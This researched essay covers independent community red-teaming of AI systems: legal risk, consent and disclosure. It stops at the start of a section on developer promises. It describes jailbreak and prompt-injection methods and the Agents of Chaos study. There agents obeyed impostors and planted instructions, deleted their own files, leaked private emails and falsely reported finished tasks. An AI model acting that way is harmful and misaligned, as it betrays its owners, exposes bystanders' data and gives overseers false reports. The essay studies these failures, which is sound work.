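# Community-run security research on AI systems: consent, disclosure and ethics review

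## What is community-run security research on AI systems?

Community-run security research on AI systems is the search for safety and security flaws in AI products by independent researchers. These are people who do not work for the developer (the company or group that builds the AI model or product and could change it), and no employer, university or other institution is responsible for their project. Some work alone, while others meet online, choose a system to test and divide the work in a chat channel. Whether research is independent depends on the project rather than the person. A lecturer who tests a chatbot with friends at weekends, without her university's involvement, is doing independent research, but the same tests would be university research if she ran them as part of her job.

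Community-run security research on AI systems takes its methods and most of its norms from the older practice of looking for bugs in software. Software researchers mostly examine code, often on their own machines. An AI system, by contrast, may hold conversations, remember them and act on what it reads, so a test can easily involve people who never agreed to take part.

### What the researchers test and what they look for

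A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to what it receives. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, files or a command line, so it can act as well as answer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had their own email accounts, kept notes between conversations and could install software on the machines they ran on. A chatbot that fails usually gives a bad answer, whereas one of these agents wiped its own email set-up to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had given it. The secret remained in the mailbox.

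Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn its weaknesses. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the term to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security later adopted the term for simulated break-ins. With generative AI, it now also covers attempts to provoke a model into hateful, biased or wrong answers. The method favours small groups. Shapira and colleagues, defending their own approach, point out that a single concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes a great deal of evidence. However, a counterexample shows only that a failure is possible, not how often it happens.

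Two kinds of attack come up often in this research. A jailbreak is an input, usually written by the user, that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page, an email or a database entry, and the system follows them as if its user had written them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the difficulty of defending against prompt injection to the fact that neither the user nor the developer controls this material. Shapira and colleagues give a more basic reason, which is that a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text), and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts the model should obey. They conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of these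 systems and cannot be fixed like an ordinary bug. If they are right, a developer may be able to fix only part of the problem when a researcher reports such a flaw.

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what a test turns up: any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a stated or implied safety or security policy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting system, define it in much this way. On their definition a flaw need not involve an attacker, and it need not have hurt anyone yet. Once harm has occurred, they speak of an incident. Three narrower terms matter as well:

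- A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that an attacker could exploit.
- A behavioural flaw is an undesirable pattern in what a model says or does, such as flattery or manipulation, for which there may be no specific fix.
- A transferable flaw also works on other developers' systems. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that flaws often transfer between similar systems, and that researchers who report one often tell a single developer and leave out the other firms it affects.

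### Independent, contracted and in-house testing

Most AI testing is not community-run. Longpre and Appel classify evaluations by their distance from the developer. First-party testing is in-house, second-party testing is under contract, and third-party testing has no contract with the developer. They note grey areas all along this scale.

In-house testers have salaries, technical knowledge of the product and access that outsiders don't get, but they may lack freedom. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and that non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Developers also bring outsiders into their testing but keep control by setting the task. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, and researchers at Anthropic once instructed several hundred crowdworkers to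 "make the AI behave badly".

In contracted evaluation, outside organisations test a model by agreement with its developer, whether or not they are paid. The best-known is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as an early example of outside scrutiny of a company's own risk assessment, but finds that such assessments vary widely in scope, access, rigour and openness. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and committed to "embedding" independent evaluators, with employee-like privileges and access to models before release. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings arose soon afterwards, and argues that the practice still depends on the goodwill of a few companies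 that control the terms.

Volunteers work without the kind of contract proposed for embedded evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such a contract cover access rights, the handling of security and information, the evaluator's independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection. It proposes giving the evaluator the same access as the developer's own senior staff who do similar work. An independent volunteer normally has only an ordinary customer's access. No agreement tells her how to store what she finds, and her only legal protection comes from the law and the developer's published terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that people who probe the models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. Without a contract, the developer also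 has no contractual say over what the volunteer tests or publishes.

Of the three, university research is the hardest to distinguish from community-run research. An academic group with no contract is also a third party in Longpre and Appel's scheme, and it often works with the same public products. The difference is that a university answers for the study and normally has an ethics committee and lawyers. Even this distinction is not always clear. *Agents of Chaos* came out of a laboratory at Northeastern University, yet 8 of its 38 authors give their affiliation as "Independent Researcher". They took part in a university study, which is different from running a study without a university.

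### Norms for systems and norms for people

Security researchers meet their obligations to the makers and users of a faulty product mainly through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the process as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the relevant parties share it, and disclosing the vulnerability and its remedies to others, including the public. The Center's page on *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* names five main roles: finder, reporter, vendor, deployer (whoever must install the fix) and coordinator. The page allows for other roles, but these five all concern the product and its repair, and none covers a person whose private messages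 appear in the evidence.

In the US, a committee that reviews research on people before it starts is called an institutional review board (IRB); other countries have research ethics committees. A board checks, among other things, for informed consent, which is agreement to take part in a study, given freely by someone who understands what it involves. US boards apply federal regulations called the Common Rule. Under these regulations, as the University of South Alabama's *Common Rule Revisions* presents them to its researchers, a human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains and uses information by interacting with them or intervening in their life, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Neither definition mentions or excludes software.

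Published work suggests that the two sets of norms have stayed far apart. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) examined 1,154 security papers, of which 257 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Of the 116 papers on studies with or involving human subjects, 102 discussed ethical considerations, 64 mentioned informed consent, and 99 mentioned approval by a review board. Only 52 of the roughly 1,040 remaining papers, about 5 percent, mentioned a board. Many of those studies presumably affected nobody and had no need for approval. The counts also reflect only what researchers reported, which may differ from what they did. Even so, security researchers seem to go to a board when they have already decided that their study is about people, and otherwise think about vendors. In nine papers, researchers said they wanted a board's approval but had no access to one, as is normal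 for volunteers.

Testing an AI system that talks to people falls under both sets of norms. The test input may be whatever other users write, the system's memory may contain their messages, and the proof of a flaw is often a transcript with someone's words in it. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent gave a person who was not its owner a list of 124 email records, and then the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Shapira and colleagues published the study's full chat log on a public website. Participation was voluntary and most participants were researchers who knew about the experiment, so the harm was probably small. But the paper's ethics statement is about the concentration of power over AI and does not cover consent.

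This problem is older than language models. The US Department of Homeland Security set up a commission on it in 2010, in response to what Bit by Bit's *Four principles* calls the ethical failures of computer security researchers. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), the resulting framework, starts from the observation that technology puts distance between researchers and the people their work affects. A researcher who studies a network or a malicious program may never meet its users and so overlook them. Dittrich and colleagues propose judging a study by its "human-harming potential" more than by whether it formally involves human subjects. By that standard, an experiment on a chat agent deserves ethical scrutiny even if the researchers are interested only in the software.

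The Menlo Report includes independent researchers in its intended audience. It recommends no particular means of enforcement and instead expresses hope for more consistent self-regulation. Scientists with an institutional ethics board can apply the report's principles through an existing procedure, but a group of volunteers has to create its own.

### An invented example

In an invented case, five volunteers in three countries meet in an online forum about AI security. Two hold university posts but regard the project as a hobby and have not asked their universities about it. The group sets up an AI agent on a public chat server with several hundred members and leaves it running for two weeks. The agent answers questions, accepts private messages and remembers what people tell it. A notice on the server identifies the agent as an AI but does not mention a study.

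In the second week, one of the volunteers finds that a certain kind of planted text makes the agent treat a stranger as its owner. The group swaps in models from two other developers and finds that they have the same flaw. During one of these tests, the agent posts several private messages in an open channel. They came from a member of the server who had been chatting with the agent about a family matter and knew nothing of the experiment. The volunteers delete the post within minutes, but the messages remain in their logs, which are their best evidence of the flaw.

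The invented case is technically unremarkable. Like it, *Agents of Chaos* lasted two weeks, took place on chat servers, used models from two developers and found agents disclosing private correspondence. But its servers were private, twenty recruited AI researchers probed the agents, and the owner whose bank details and health problems one agent disclosed was a fictional character. In the invented case, the volunteers have no institution behind them, the server is public, and a real bystander is involved.

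Their situation raises nine questions.

1. Who takes up this kind of work, and how do five strangers in three countries divide it and settle who is in charge?
2. Were they allowed to run the tests at all, given the laws of three countries and the terms of three developers?
3. Does an ethics board have any say? Two of the five have universities, though neither university knows about the project.
4. Whose consent did they need: the bystander's, that of every member of the server, that of the people who run it, or the developers' too?
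5. Had a board reviewed the plan beforehand, would the bystander's messages have stayed private, or would the review mainly have delayed the discovery of the flaw?
6. Can the volunteers follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure when three vendors share the flaw and perhaps none of them can fully repair it?
7. To whom do they send the report, and what will the recipient do with it?
8. When should they publish, and can they show enough to be believed without handing attackers a method or exposing the bystander a second time?
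9. How much evidence stands behind the usual answers to these questions, and what kind of study would supply the rest?

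## Who does the work, and how do they organise it?

Independent testing of AI systems takes at least five forms: one person working alone, an online community that trades jailbreaks, a group formed for a single study, a public event, and a prize competition. They differ mainly in who has authority over the work. Someone who tests alone answers only to the law and the developer, while an entrant in a competition works towards a target someone else has chosen.

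The first two forms spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Attacking a machine-learning model had usually taken technical skill, but anyone who can write a sentence can try to mislead a chatbot. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes people posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, often within hours of a new model's release, and sometimes collecting them on personal blogs. The record was scattered, but a few very active people kept repositories and Twitter accounts that others, including the developers, used for reference. Newcomers could join in easily. In an experiment with 92 people by Yu and colleagues, cited in the same paper, participants without relevant training jailbroke models, though those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

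A competition narrows the task. In HackAPrompt, a global contest, entrants nearly always had to make a model output one fixed phrase, at ten levels with different constraints. The organisers collected a large set of jailbreaks. Inie and colleagues question whether the imposed goal influenced the strategies entrants used. It probably did, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find flaws nobody has thought of. However, thousands of attempts at one target are much easier to compare than thousands of unrelated screenshots.

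The best-known public event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The AI Village, a volunteer community within the convention, and its partner organisations let visitors test eight language models on 21 challenges. About 2,200 people took part and held more than 17,000 conversations with the models. The Village ran a second event in August 2024, where 495 participants examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and wrote up the flaws they found. A panel from the developer judged the reports and paid cash for those it accepted, much like a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope).

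The table shows how authority, money and credit usually fall in each form. Individual projects vary.

| Form | Who sets the rules | Who pays | Who gets the credit | Who can stop a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone researcher | The researcher, within the law and the developer's terms | The researcher | The researcher, under a real name or a pseudonym | The researcher, or the developer by closing the account |
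| Jailbreaking community | Moderators, but only for what members post | Each member | Whoever posts first, if others acknowledge it | Each member for their own tests, or the developer |
| Group formed for one study | Whoever starts the study | The founders, or a grant | The authors of the paper | Whoever controls the machines and accounts |
| Public event | The organisers, by agreement with the developers | Sponsors and developers | The organisers, and participants who win prizes | The organisers |
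| Prize competition | The organisers or the sponsor | The sponsor | The winners, and the organisers who publish the data | The organisers |

Only events and competitions give someone recognised power to stop everyone's testing at once. A moderator on a jailbreaking forum can delete a post or expel its author, but the author can carry on testing elsewhere. A group formed for one study could in principle give one member this power before the study starts, if it thinks to do so.

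### Who the testers are

A study by Inie and colleagues, published in PLOS One in January 2025, gives an unusually detailed account of the people involved. The researchers interviewed 28 practitioners by video call in December 2022 and January 2023. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from the interviews rather than test an existing one. They first approached the people most active in discussing and demonstrating jailbreaks online, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewers did not reveal the study's aims until the debriefing, and they asked interviewees to share their screens and attack a model live. This produced 1,603 minutes of video, in which the researchers marked more than 2,000 passages with 265 tags. They judged 28 interviews enough because the later ones added little to their categories.

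The interviewees included a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), a game designer, an artist, several kinds of academic, and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Their employers included Microsoft, Google, Scale AI and several universities. Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time, so even people with relevant jobs often worked outside any established role. The group mixed hobbyists and professionals, and not all were independent researchers in the strict sense. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

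Inie and colleagues used these interviews to define red teaming of language models as a manual, non-malicious search for a system's limits that depends heavily on team effort. The main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm that language models might do. The researchers also sorted what people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The dependence on others blurs the line between the lone tester and the community, since someone who works alone may well start from what strangers have posted and then post their own results.

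The word "non-malicious" deserves more caution than the rest of the definition. Someone who jailbreaks models to commit fraud has good reason to avoid public forums and decline a recorded interview, so a search that starts with the most visible posters and moves on to their acquaintances will miss most such people. The study's working definition also covers people who share their results with peers "for the benefit of model development and public knowledge", which excludes an attacker who keeps a method secret and uses it for profit, however similar the technique. The evidence on motives comes mainly from what interviewees said about themselves, and one interviewee joined the researchers in analysing the transcripts because they valued his knowledge of societal perspectives.

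None of this suggests that the 28 interviewees were lying. The study is good evidence that an open and sociable community of well-meaning testers existed in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, but it can't show what share of all the people who jailbreak models mean well. Well-meaning testers can also cause harm by accident, and the scope for that has grown since the interviews. The interviewees were mostly getting chat models to produce unwanted text, whereas an agent with an email account can do damage that neither its owner nor the tester intended.

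### "Agents of Chaos" as a working group

*Agents of Chaos* is a university study, but it was organised much like a volunteer group, as readers can see from its public logs. It started when Andy Arditi explored OpenClaw, a new open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging services, stored memory and software tools. He wrote software for running OpenClaw agents on separate cloud machines and encouraged others in the Bau Lab at Northeastern University to play with them. In February 2026 the lab turned this into an experiment with six agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, a machine that ran day and night, an email account, and command-line access, which let it run programs and change files. People talked to the agents by email and on two Discord chat servers.

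People joined informally. The researchers first gave the agents lab members' names and told them to greet each person, so some people's first contact with the experiment was an email from an agent. The researchers then invited everyone in the lab, along with "interested collaborators", to try to break the agents. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. Some people who made requests of the agents had no connection to the lab, and the agents' owners had not introduced them. Bau Lab's web page about the agents, *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*, also invites anybody interested in autonomous agents to a Discord server where agents and researchers meet. Shapira and colleagues describe the study's servers as private, and the page does not identify this server as one of them.

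The limits on the experiment were mostly technical. Each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files, and owners could choose which of their accounts, such as a calendar, to open to it. But the agent could install software and use outside services on the internet. The researchers put no restrictions on its use of tools, let it rewrite its own operating instructions, and in some cases gave it administrator rights. The paper lists no forbidden attacks and no conditions under which a test had to end.

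People decided when to stop as they went along. One participant sent an agent more than ten emails with large attachments and ended the test once the email server had stopped working. Another time, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and the owner of one panicked and took it down, though a person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages. An agent called Ash had published the names of six lab researchers without asking them, and one researcher used this to extract bigger and bigger concessions until Ash agreed to leave its own Discord server. Ash's owner, Chris Wendler, ended the episode by messaging Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone.

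Whoever administered the machine therefore had the final say, and otherwise testers relied on their own judgement. The five volunteers in the invented case would end up with the same arrangement if they never discussed who was in charge. Control would fall to the one whose account is billed for the server, and the other four might discover this only when the group disagreed about whether to switch the agent off.

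The experiment spread beyond the lab even though the machines were isolated. Ash posted about its first days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and an agent from outside the lab put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for supposedly stealing a password. On 19 February, after the two weeks ended, a participant posed as Ash's owner and told it to spread an invented accusation as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several participants were asking what the message was about. A planned closing date does little to end an experiment if the agents are still running and people can still reach them.

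### What the study found

The agents' main weakness was in telling who was entitled to give them orders. They carried out most requests from non-owners unless the request looked obviously harmful. One agent, Ash, noticed when a participant changed his display name to match the owner's in an existing channel, but accepted the same false name in a new private channel and then deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. Another agent refused to hand over a Social Security number, yet forwarded the entire email that contained it. Ash also followed rules that a participant had planted in a shared online document, and at that participant's prompting it removed several people from the Discord server, including Natalie Shapira, the paper's first author. Agents sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

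The paper gives different counts of its case studies, with eleven in the abstract, ten in the introduction to the case studies and sixteen in the online version. Eleven of the sixteen form the main body, and ten of those are failures. In the other, two agents successfully helped each other download research papers. The conclusion also counts "ten substantial vulnerabilities", although one of them is a model provider's system cutting off answers on politically sensitive subjects, which many security researchers would not call a breach. The remaining five cases concern attacks that the agents resisted or requests that they learned to treat with suspicion. In one of these, two agents rejected a false claim that their owner's accounts had been hijacked, but their resistance was weaker than it looked because they checked the claim by asking one of those accounts.

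The best count of documented kinds of failure is ten. Shapira and colleagues did not record every unsuccessful attempt, though they mention that several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before somebody found a way. Without the total number of attempts, readers cannot calculate a success rate.

Some details also seem to have changed after publication. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, a news report on the study, describes a conversation between two agents that lasted at least nine days. The version of the paper online in April 2026 gives about one hour for the same experiment. A nine-day loop would be a much stronger example of wasted resources. Tangermann, in *That Escalated Quickly*, pointed out that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed when it attracted press coverage. However, the researchers published their logs, which few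 informal groups do, so outsiders can check such claims.

### Money, credit and ethics review

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge support from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Foundation's gift to establish the Kempner Institute at Harvard. They do not say who paid for the cloud machines and model use, or whether the independent researchers received any money. Whoever pays for computing in a volunteer group can end up leading it, because that person usually also controls the accounts.

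The main reward was authorship. The paper has almost twice as many authors as people who tested the agents, so some of them must have contributed in other ways. The April version lists nine authors as independent researchers, up from eight in February, because one author's affiliation changed from Northeastern to independent. Arditi, whose exploration and software made the experiment possible, is in the acknowledgements but not the author list. He may well have preferred this, but when a project grows out of one person's hobby, there is a lot of room for disagreement about who should be an author, and volunteers have no department head to settle it.

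The paper mentions no review by an ethics board and describes no procedure for obtaining consent. Northeastern may have reviewed the study or found it exempt without the authors reporting this. The authors discuss consent mainly as something the agents neglected. They treat Ash's publication of six researchers' names as a privacy violation, but do not explain what the people in their own published logs had agreed to. A volunteer group that takes the study as a model could easily repeat this omission.

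### The dispute over the set-up

The developers who maintain the OpenClaw framework objected that the study used the wrong threat model, the set of assumptions about who might attack a system and how. OpenClaw is designed as a personal assistant for one user who trusts everyone with direct access to it. The researchers put it in shared chat rooms, invited people to attack it, and gave it powers that a careful owner would have withheld. The maintainers thought the researchers had created the vulnerabilities they reported. They also complained that the study did not compare OpenClaw with similar products.

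Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, apparently made a similar complaint in a talk. According to *OpenClaw's Growth Amid AI Security Slop*, a machine-written summary of the talk, he objected that the paper described OpenClaw's architecture in detail but left out its security documentation, which advises users to isolate any agent that takes part in group chats. He also thought the researchers had run the agents with high privileges for dramatic effect. The summary may misstate his words, but readers can easily check the factual part of his complaint against the paper.

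The February 2026 version of the paper by Shapira and colleagues described the agents' unrestricted access to the command line, but its account of the set-up did not mention that this departed from OpenClaw's defaults. The April version mentions this and adds that the set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues now call the set-up a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". They do not present these changes as a reply to the maintainers, but in making them they concede the maintainers' main factual point. Both versions state that the purpose was not to criticise an unfinished product.

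The objection weakens the study as a verdict on OpenClaw used as its makers advise, because nobody tested it that way. Most of the attacks through Discord would have been much harder if the owners had followed the documentation. The study is still a valid warning about what happens when people give an agent wide powers and let strangers talk to it, since the researchers did this and recorded the results.

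The single-user threat model also leaves a gap, because strangers who are kept out of the chat room can still send the agent text. A personal assistant with a mailbox receives messages from people its owner has never met, and the test that brought down the email server used only email. The Decoder mentions separate work by the security firm Zenity Labs, which took over OpenClaw agents with manipulated documents.

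The complaint about missing comparisons is partly right. A single counterexample needs no baseline, but all six agents ran on the same framework, OpenClaw, in a configuration its makers advised against. The study therefore can't separate weaknesses of language-model agents in general from weaknesses of OpenClaw or of this installation. Its broader claims about agents rest as much on argument and other people's research as on the experiment.

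In a contracted test or a bug bounty, the tester and the developer agree on the scope before work begins, so much of this argument would have happened earlier and in private. The paper mentions no such agreement with OpenClaw's maintainers, who might not have had time for one. OpenClaw is largely a volunteer project, and according to the summary of Steinberger's talk in *OpenClaw's Growth Amid AI Security Slop*, it had received 1,142 security reports within months, most of them low-quality output from AI tools. Outside testers can still do part of this work alone by reading the product's security documentation before they start and listing every departure from the recommended settings in the first version of their paper.

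## What may an independent researcher legally test?

An independent researcher who tests an AI system can get into trouble in three ways. She may break a law against hacking or bypassing copy protection, in which case a prosecutor can charge her or a company can sue. She may break the developer's terms of service, which are a contract, and the developer can sue over that too. The developer may also close her account without going to court. Protection against one of these risks often doesn't cover the others. For example, a prosecutor's promise not to bring charges doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and a company that promises not to sue may still close her account.

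A researcher's legal position depends largely on where the system runs. If she downloads an open model and attacks it on her own computer, she uses nobody else's machine and has no account to lose, although the model's licence may restrict her. If she tests a hosted product, every test runs on the developer's computers and under the developer's terms. Testing an agent can also involve other people's systems, because the agent may have access to a mailbox or chat server that belongs to someone who doesn't know the researcher.

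### Anti-hacking law in the United States

The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its broadest provision makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Other provisions cover damage to computers. Companies can also sue under the act, usually once their losses reach $5,000 within a year.

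Congress did not define "authorization", and courts have argued over it ever since. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money, against his department's rules. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database. On the Court's reading, people exceed their access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court did not decide whether a written rule can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

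By this reasoning, someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot from her own account is probably using access she already has, even if the terms forbid jailbreaks. But a stranger's mailbox is off limits to her, and it probably makes little difference whether she gets in by persuading an agent to open it or by using a stolen password.

Developers may see even ordinary prompting as hacking. According to a 2024 post by Shayne Longpre and seven co-authors for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, OpenAI sought to have a lawsuit by *The New York Times* dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The lawsuit was about copyright, so the allegation is better evidence of how a developer may describe unwelcome testing than of what the CFAA forbids.

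In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would stop charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Its definition covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of device or service safer. The change helped software researchers, who had campaigned for it for years.

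The policy guides only federal prosecutors. States have their own hacking laws, companies can still sue, and the department could withdraw the policy. Its definition is also about security, so it is unclear whether the policy covers much of AI research. For example, a volunteer who shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others has found a flaw, but it is hardly a security flaw. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, credits the policy with bringing clarity but adds that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI systems.

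The gap is probably less dangerous than it looks, because the volunteer in this example only asked a chatbot questions from her own account, which is hard to describe as unauthorised access. People who test agents have the most reason to worry, because a question to an agent can set off an action on someone else's computer.

### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who breaks a digital lock to examine a program may violate section 1201 even if she copies nothing unlawfully.

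Congress lets the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), petitioners must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works over the next three years. The Register also weighs factors such as the effect on research and on the market for the works. Security researchers won such an exemption years ago.

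In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an equivalent exemption for research on generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for security researchers, met Copyright Office staff that August with Longpre and his colleague Kevin Klyman. They wanted the exemption to cover good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI generally, not just its security or safety, according to the council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). The Librarian rejected the request in October, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

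The reasoning was more favorable to researchers than the result. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Librarian acknowledged the benefits of AI red teaming, and that the Copyright Office concluded that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. The Register also attributed much of the trouble researchers described to companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption from copyright law would not have changed that, because a company can close an account without relying on section 1201.

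Supporters of the petition claimed a partial victory. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* describes the ruling as lowering the legal risk but falling short of the protection they had requested. They had campaigned for the exemption, so they had every reason to present the result favorably. The Office's view should carry weight with a judge, but it doesn't bind a court in a private lawsuit. The words "on their own" also matter, because a ruling about jailbreaks offers little reassurance to a researcher who combines a jailbreak with a broken password gate.

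Companies try to apply section 1201 to online services. Google sued SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results, and in July 2026 a judge dismissed the suit but left Google free to refile, as Techdirt reported. The case was about scraping rather than safety research, but a volunteer who automates thousands of queries against a hosted model and gets around the limits on her account has reason to follow it.

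The security-research exemption should continue after the round of renewals now under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* describes its notice of 28 October 2026, which announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption needs a fuller hearing because opponents objected. Computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin petitioned to renew the security-research exemption in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*.

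The Office has also sorted the requests for new and expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its overview of the proceeding names only one, on repair, so it doesn't show whether any of the other nine covers AI research. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

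### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. As passed, the act contained no defence for good-faith research, and US Justice Department policy does not apply to UK prosecutions, so a British volunteer needs permission from whoever controls the system.

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional access to information systems "without right", at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Each country has its own rules, and their treatment of researchers differs. Belgium, for example, has protected people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith since 2023, if they report promptly and do no more than they need to. A group with members in several EU countries can't assume that one member's protection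 extends to the rest.

Newer EU law mostly concerns manufacturers. The reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, began on 11 September 2026. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, writes in its newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) that these duties require manufacturers to have a working policy for coordinated disclosure and to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. This makes it more likely that someone will read a volunteer's report, but it does not give the volunteer a right to run the test.

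The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) includes a voluntary chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to these models, and not to take legal action against those evaluators over their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service or misuse people's data, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Evaluators have to apply under criteria the company publishes, so this commitment does not protect volunteers who start testing without being accepted.

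### Terms of service and closed accounts

Volunteers are much more likely to run into problems with the developer's terms of service than to be prosecuted, which will never happen to most of them. Companies typically attach a usage policy that lists forbidden outputs and activities, and anyone who breaches the policy also breaches the terms. A red teamer who gets a model to produce something forbidden is therefore in breach, and often the attempt alone is a breach.

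*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) examined the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, a policy brief based on the paper, reports that none of the seven gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Several had legal protections for conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but these didn't cover research on a model's outputs. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith.

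Two companies went further. Cohere permitted stress testing and adversarial attacks, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. The word "academic" might exclude a volunteer, and Longpre and his co-authors found the protection's scope somewhat ambiguous.

Account closures were harder to study than written policies because companies revealed little about how they enforced their rules. Researchers often had no formal way to justify themselves or appeal. Longpre and colleagues were worried that the possibility of a ban would discourage researchers, because a banned researcher also loses the account for all her other work. This is plausible, and the paper reports that some researchers feared it. But those reports don't establish how many bans occurred, and we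 can't tell from the policies how many people gave up a project because of one.

The paper proposed two voluntary safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people who keep to stated rules. The difference between the two has shaped the debate since.

- Under a *legal safe harbor*, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows established disclosure practice. If a dispute arises, the researcher has to justify her conduct afterwards.
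- Under a *technical safe harbor*, the developer promises not to close or restrict the account of someone doing such research. Independent reviewers could approve projects in advance, or at least hear appeals against suspensions.

The technical promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, is harder to keep than the legal one. A company can take its time deciding whether to sue, but its systems have to react to suspicious accounts within minutes, when a red teamer and a criminal may be typing the same thing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged this problem and thought outside reviewers could solve it. They also pointed out that if nothing changes, the rules will deter only people who care about rules, and criminals will keep looking for flaws.

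More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. In June 2024, three of its authors took it to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists. They argued that companies were implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated safety flaws.

### What developers promise now

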